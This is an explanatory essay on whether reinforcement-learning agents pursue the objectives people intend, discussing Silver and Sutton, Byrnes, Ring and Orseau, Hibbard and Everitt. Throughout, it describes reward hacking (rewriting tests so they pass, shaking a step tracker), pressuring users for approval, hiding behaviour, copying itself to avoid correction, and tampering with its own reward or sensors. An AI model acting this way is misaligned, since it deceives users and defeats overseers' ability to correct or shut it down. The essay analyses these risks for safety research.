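|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and labels | People's time | Usually close to the people who supplied the data | Situations that people recorded | Fairly easy, by changing the examples | Copies mistakes and does badly in unfamiliar situations |
| Experience with a given reward | Many attempts, usually in a simulator | Can exceed people | Whatever the agent can reach | Depends on how well people can specify the reward | Never finds the reward, or exploits a flaw in it |
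| Votes or confidence as a reward | Computing, but no labels | Mostly limited to what the model can already sometimes do | For votes, questions whose answers can be compared | Hard, because the reward follows the model's own output | Grows more certain of wrong answers |
| Built-in drives | Many attempts | High for exploration, unclear for any particular task | Potentially broad | Hard, because the drive does not rank outcomes as people would | Pursues noise or learns useless skills |
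| Human data followed by experience | Some of people's time and fewer attempts | Can exceed people | Recorded situations and those the agent reaches from them | Through both the examples and the reward | Stays too close to human habits, or loses them while pursuing a poor reward |

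## Whether objectives found this way are the ones people intend

An agent that learns from its own experience can become very good at pursuing an objective nobody wanted. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) hope to prevent this with rewards that come from measured results and that users can adjust.

### Rewards built from measured signals

An expert who rates a health assistant's advice usually does so before anyone has followed it. Silver and Sutton call this "prejudgement" and argue that it limits the agent, which cannot learn a strategy that the expert underrates. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure the consequences of the agent's actions, such as a user's resting heart rate, a student's exam results or the strength of a new material. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by reporting that a cake was tasty after eating it, rather than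 by judging the recipe.

No single signal would suit every user, so a neural network would turn the agent's interactions with the user and the environment into one reward. In a simple version, the network would choose weights for a list of signals:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is a measured signal and each w is its weight. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might put weight on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. If the user asks to learn Spanish, it might put all the weight on exam results. The agent tries to raise R, while the user's satisfaction gradually changes how the network calculates R. If the user complains of sore knees after a month of long walks, the network could shift weight from steps to sleep, so one complaint can redirect a lot of learning that itself needs no human data.

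Silver and Sutton apply this to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI system turns the Earth into paperclips because its reward counts paperclips. They expect the network to change the reward once people show concern, but concede that this does not guarantee perfect alignment. They also concede that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods, and that agents that do not reason as people do may be harder to interpret.

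In this scheme, the agent finds its own strategy and the network learns part of the objective, but the designers still supply the final criterion, the user's satisfaction.

### Gaming the measure

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn by reinforcement, but in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that the plan in “The Era of Experience” would produce agents that don't care whether people live or die.

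An agent can raise a measure without producing the result people wanted, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker and record more steps in eight hours than almost anyone walks in a day. If the reward is the user's hours of sleep, the agent could drug the user. If it is a score on a Spanish exam, the agent could bribe the examiner.

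Agents already pursue unintended objectives on a small scale. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent collected points by spinning its boat in circles instead of finishing the race. A model that is rewarded when its code passes a set of tests can replace the tests with ones that always pass. Byrnes sees small but increasing amounts of callous behaviour in language models that developers train heavily by reinforcement. Commenters on the essay cite OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as evidence that even a little of this training can produce reward hacking. The Intuitor model also added an easy, already solved problem to its answers to raise its confidence score.

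User feedback may not solve the problem. Byrnes imagines a network that chooses weights for 100 signals, guided by a user who presses a "good" or "bad" button. If the agent can game every signal, changing the weights only changes which signals it games. If the feedback itself counts as reward, the agent can get more reward by pressuring the user to press "good".

This argument is weaker for agents of limited ability. If a user's tracker shows 57,600 steps but their trousers still don't fit, they will complain, and the network can then stop rewarding steps. The dispute is therefore mainly about agents that can foresee the complaint and prevent it. Byrnes also gives examples rather than a proof to support the claim that every choice of weights is dangerous.

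### When learned values depart from the reward

An agent can also pursue an unintended goal when its reward is accurate. Many reinforcement learning agents judge a plan with a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward the plan will bring. The true reward arrives only after the agent acts. Training brings the estimate closer to the true reward, but they can still differ in unfamiliar situations. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that fitted its training but differs from the intended one elsewhere.

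Suppose a cleaning robot receives a reward of 1 for each bin it empties, and every bin in its training was green. Its value function might give a value of 1 to emptying any green container. In a new house, it empties a green plant pot and receives nothing. A simple learning rule then corrects the value V:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is the reward and α is the learning rate. With α = ½, the value of emptying the pot falls from 1 to ½ after one mistake and to 1/16 after four. But if the green container is an antique vase that breaks on the first attempt, the correction comes too late. The robot may also undervalue an action that brings a reward. If it gives emptying red bins a value of −0.1, it will never empty one, so it will never discover that doing so brings a reward too.

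Byrnes, who holds that human brains also learn by reinforcement, gives an example from people. Many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although taking it would feel good. They act on their learned values rather than pursue a reward they have never experienced. Some people with an addiction take a medicine such as naltrexone, which changes how rewarding the drug feels. This seems sensible to the person, but to a programmer who had written the reward function, it would look like an agent rewriting it.

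Byrnes expects continued learning to correct most such errors, and worries mainly about actions that cannot be undone and situations that the agent deliberately avoids. One commenter thinks this understates the problem, because many goals can fit all the rewards an agent has received, just as many rewards can fit the same behaviour. The differences between these goals may not show until the agent faces questions that no reward has covered. For example, two people with similar everyday values could disagree about whether a suffering computer program matters.

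### When correction stops working

Developers usually deal with both problems by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. This works well with today's agents, and Byrnes expects it to keep working for some time.

Correcting an agent fails, according to Byrnes, once the agent plans well enough to treat correction as an obstacle. Just as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects its programmers to stop it from shaking the tracker could hide what it was doing, or copy itself to another computer first. Developers might see early signs of this behaviour, but they might also train the agent until the signs disappeared and wrongly conclude that they had solved the problem.

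One commenter guesses that someone sympathetic to Silver would accept that the sketch is incomplete but expect researchers to improve it before agents can do irreparable damage. Byrnes answers that nobody knows whether the problem has a solution, and that companies can keep making money from capable agents without finding one.

Another commenter suggests that reward hacking will hold back capabilities too. If a million AI researchers wrote papers that looked good but didn't work, AI progress would stall until people learned to specify rewards properly, and those methods might also help to align the agents. Byrnes proposes a way around this. An investor could tell an agent to earn a billion dollars and reward it, by pressing a button, only after the money had been in the bank for a while. The investor doesn't need to understand the agent's methods, and the approach works until the agent can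 seize the button. If this is right, commercial pressure won't force developers to solve the problem in time. But the approach assumes that agents will learn to pursue a reward that comes only at the end of a very long task, where exploration is hardest.

Another reply is that an agent will form its values while it is still too weak to coerce anyone, so its attempts to pressure people would bring negative feedback and it would learn not to try. Byrnes objects that this is like expecting that a chess program will never discover a queen sacrifice because it has learned not to lose its queen. An agent able to run a company or do original science would have to keep looking for strategies that seemed bad at first.

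The comparison shows that early lessons may not last, but it doesn't show that an agent will retest all of them. The drug example suggests that some may never be retested, since people can avoid a rewarding experience all their lives. Byrnes accepts that such avoidance can happen but has seen no reason to expect it to preserve the particular values people want.

Limiting how far ahead the agent plans may be more practical. An agent rewarded only for the user's fitness over the next hour has little reason to gather money or prevent its own shutdown. Byrnes agrees that this could reduce the danger, but it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton hope to gain. Another option is to restrict what an agent can do and regularly reset its memory, so that it cannot learn how to defeat its safeguards. These controls protect people from the agent's objective but do not correct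 it. One commenter would use agents under such controls to help with alignment research.

### The delusion box

The paint shaker is an example of a more general problem, because an agent that acts on the world can also act on its own sensors. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which sits between the environment and the agent. The box initially passes observations through unchanged, but at each step the agent can program it to replace the true observation with any other.

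They considered four theoretical agents that, like AIXI, weigh many possible environments and plan as well as possible. A reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to show the maximum, 1, at every step. Let P be its confidence that the box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Its expected reward per step is then

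With the box: at least P

Without the box: at most P·r̄ + (1 − P)

The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not before. If r̄, the average reward for honest work, is 0.5, this threshold is 67%. If r̄ is 0.9, the threshold is 91%. Higher rewards for honest work only delay the decision, because the agent can test the box until it is nearly certain.

A goal-seeking agent succeeds when its observations match a description of the goal, so it can also succeed by using a box that changes what it observes. Each extra step halves the value of success. If reaching the goal takes four steps and faking the observation takes one, using the box is worthwhile when P, the probability that the faking works, exceeds 2¹⁻⁴, or 12.5%. A prediction-seeking agent, which is rewarded for correct predictions, programs the box to show something easy to predict, such as an endless row of zeros.

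Only a knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to avoid using the delusion box most of the time. It seeks observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can, and an observation it wrote itself gives it almost no information about the outside world. This supports using information gain as a built-in drive. However, Ring and Orseau's environments contain no true randomness, and in a noisy world this kind of agent might tune its sensors to static, like the curious agents that watched the noisy television. An agent that seeks only knowledge also has no reason to do anything else for people.

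A deluded agent may still be dangerous, because it would lose its fake rewards if someone changed its program. Ring and Orseau therefore considered environments that can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. They suggest that a goal-seeking agent might hide, negotiate or eliminate threats to find a safe place to use the box. These are informal arguments about ideal agents, and Ring and Orseau label most of their claims "statements" instead of theorems.

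### Valuing the modelled world

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes scoring the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations, which removes the agent's reason to falsify those observations. An agent that values a warm room gains nothing from holding a match under the thermometer, because its model predicts that the match won't warm the room.

Hibbard compares this to caring about dogs that are out of sight in the kitchen. Their owner wants them to be happy, judges how they are from what he knows, and would gain nothing from an illusion about them. The paper shows by example that such agents don't delude themselves, but it doesn't prove this for a broad class. Hibbard also accepts that the method can't work if the designers know nothing about the environment.

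The agent also needs an accurate model. Hibbard (2013) argues in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an inaccurate model would cause simpler disasters first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. This argument holds for large errors, but a model can be accurate enough to keep an agent safe and still be wrong about whether a user is happy.

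Even if an agent's model is good, rewards based on its beliefs work only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. One version of the model might represent 90% confidence that a room is warm as (0.9, 0.1), while a later version represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function always treats the first number as the probability that the room is warm, the update reverses the agent's objective even though the room hasn't changed. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) makes this point with a similar example.

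According to *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an agent that is still learning what to value may bias the evidence it learns from towards goals that are easier to satisfy, even if it has no reason to fake its success. For example, an agent unsure whether its owner wants a warm room or a cold one could arrange to hear only the comments that favour whichever is easier to provide.

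### Protecting the reward function from the agent

The delusion box changes the information that reaches the reward function. An agent might instead change the function itself, or prevent people from correcting it. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The function is corrected if the agent walks past the user. The agent can also change the rewards for rocks and diamonds itself by stepping on two special squares.

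| How the agent chooses | What the best such agent does |
|---|---|
| Maximises all the reward it will receive | Changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds pay, then collects both |
| Judges the future by its current reward function, and plans for later changes to that function | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Judges the future by its current reward function, and plans as if that function will never change | Neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and ends up collecting diamonds |
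| Treats the user's correction as evidence about a fixed objective it can't see | Goes straight to the user, then collects diamonds |

The agent that plans as if nothing will change is the most relevant to Byrnes's argument. It can otherwise plan well, but it has no reason to resist correction because it doesn't consider how a correction would change its later behaviour. Q-learning, a common method, may already produce agents roughly like this, while some versions of another method, SARSA, may produce agents that learn to protect their current reward.

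So a capable agent need not plan around its correction. But Everitt and colleagues' analysis assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the reward function, for instance, the agent might have an incentive to change it to seem more cooperative. The results concern incentives in simplified models, not the behaviour of trained systems. They don't show how to specify a good reward, and they don't cover an agent whose learned goal differs from its reward.

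### Knowing what someone wants without wanting it

An agent that could infer people's goals would still need a reward from its designers, because knowing what people want doesn't determine what the agent wants. Byrnes gives the example of a man named Ahmed, who is standing in a queue. An onlooker can learn that Ahmed wants ice cream, that the queue leads to it and that nobody minds his being there. These facts about the world don't make the onlooker want to join the queue, and the onlooker will join only if they already like ice cream. Knowledge of another's goals can also be used against them, as when hunters work out what an animal wants in order to kill it.

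Byrnes thinks people overlook this because most have innate social drives. For example, they are a little more inclined to join a queue if they see someone they admire in it. An agent trained from scratch on heart rates and exam results would have no such drives unless its designers built them in, and Byrnes argues that nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that does this.

Assistance games build the missing connection into the agent's design. A person and an agent share one objective, the person's, but only the person knows what it is. The agent treats what the person does and says as evidence about it. Everitt and colleagues discuss the best-known version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. The agent in the table that goes straight to the user works this way.

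An agent that is unsure what the user wants has a reason to ask. Suppose it is 60% confident that the user wants rocks and 40% confident that they want diamonds. Collecting the right thing is worth 1 and collecting the wrong thing is worth −1. If the agent collects rocks without asking, its expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If asking takes time worth 0.1 but always gets the right answer, its expected value is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. With these values, the agent should ask whenever its confidence in the more likely goal is below 95%.

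Above 95%, however, it stops asking. The main objection to assistance games is that an agent with a wrong model of the person can become confident in the wrong goal and then ignore corrections. Suppose it is 90% confident that the user wants rocks, and the user says "diamonds". By Bayes' rule, its new odds of rocks against diamonds are

9 × (1 − q)/q

Here q is the probability, according to the agent's model, that the user names the right goal. If q is 0.95, the odds in favor of rocks fall to about 0.47, so the agent becomes 68% confident in diamonds and switches. If q is 0.6, the odds are still 6 to 1 and the agent keeps collecting rocks. It would take six such corrections to make it switch, if it treated each as independent. At q = 0.5, no number of corrections would make it switch.

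The agent can't learn q by checking the user's statements against the true objective, because it never observes that objective. Everitt and colleagues point out that the designers have to specify how people's behaviour relates to their goals, usually by assuming that people are noisily rational. That assumption doesn't hold for someone the agent has deceived or pressured. An agent that ignores a correction may be right, for instance if a tired user has pressed the wrong key, but an agent with a bad model of the user will be just as confident.

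As a fallback, designers can let users replace the learning process and make the agent plan as if this will never happen. The agent then has no reason to resist when people switch off its faulty model of them. Everitt and colleagues also warn that an agent eager to learn someone's preferences might interrogate them by force. Agents that learn from people therefore still need limits on how they obtain evidence.

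### Failures of human feedback

An agent can also exploit flaws in human ratings, without tampering with a sensor. Suppose raters approve 80% of correct but plain answers and 85% of polished answers with a hidden error. An agent that maximises approval will learn to give the polished wrong answer every time. If the raters tested each answer first and rejected the nine out of ten wrong answers they caught, they would approve only 8.5% of wrong answers, and the agent would get more approval by answering correctly.

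Flattery works in a similar way. Byrnes describes someone who presses the reward button for a plausible plan that flatters their ego, then regrets it when the plan fails. Waiting for results before pressing the button would fix this, which supports Silver and Sutton's preference for measured consequences, but it isn't possible for every task. Byrnes concedes that the button would be a poor way to train an agent to do alignment research, because experts have disagreed for years about which arguments in the field are right, so the agent would learn to produce whatever convinced them.

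Strong training against a learned model of human ratings can also produce nonsense. Byrnes gives the example of a language model that repeats the word "bean" because the rating model happens to score that highly. Developers normally prevent this with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, similar to the penalty that kept Dreamer 4 close to its imitation policy.

Measuring results doesn't remove these problems if the measurement is itself a human reaction. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more "likes". A "like" is a grounded signal in Silver and Sutton's sense, and they list it as a possible reward. An algorithm that gets more likes by making people anxious raises the measure without serving them better. Silver and Sutton's plan to correct such rewards with reports of satisfaction has the same weakness,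 since people can be satisfied by something that harms them.

Measured rewards are therefore safest when they record the result people want and the agent cannot change the record. A materials agent whose samples go to an independent laboratory is a good candidate for such rewards. A personal assistant that talks to its user all day is a much worse candidate, because the user's mood and beliefs are part of the score and the assistant can influence them.

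A language model learns in pretraining to produce what people would write, so it picks up much of their ordinary kindness and respect for rules, along with their mistakes. Better measurement cannot supply that kindness or respect for rules. Byrnes regards a language model's apparent niceness as some real evidence of how it will behave, but would not trust the same behaviour from an agent trained almost entirely by reinforcement, which might be kind only while kindness was rewarded. Most current systems combine the two kinds of training, and the more of a system's behaviour comes from reinforcement, the less we can predict from its pretraining on human data.
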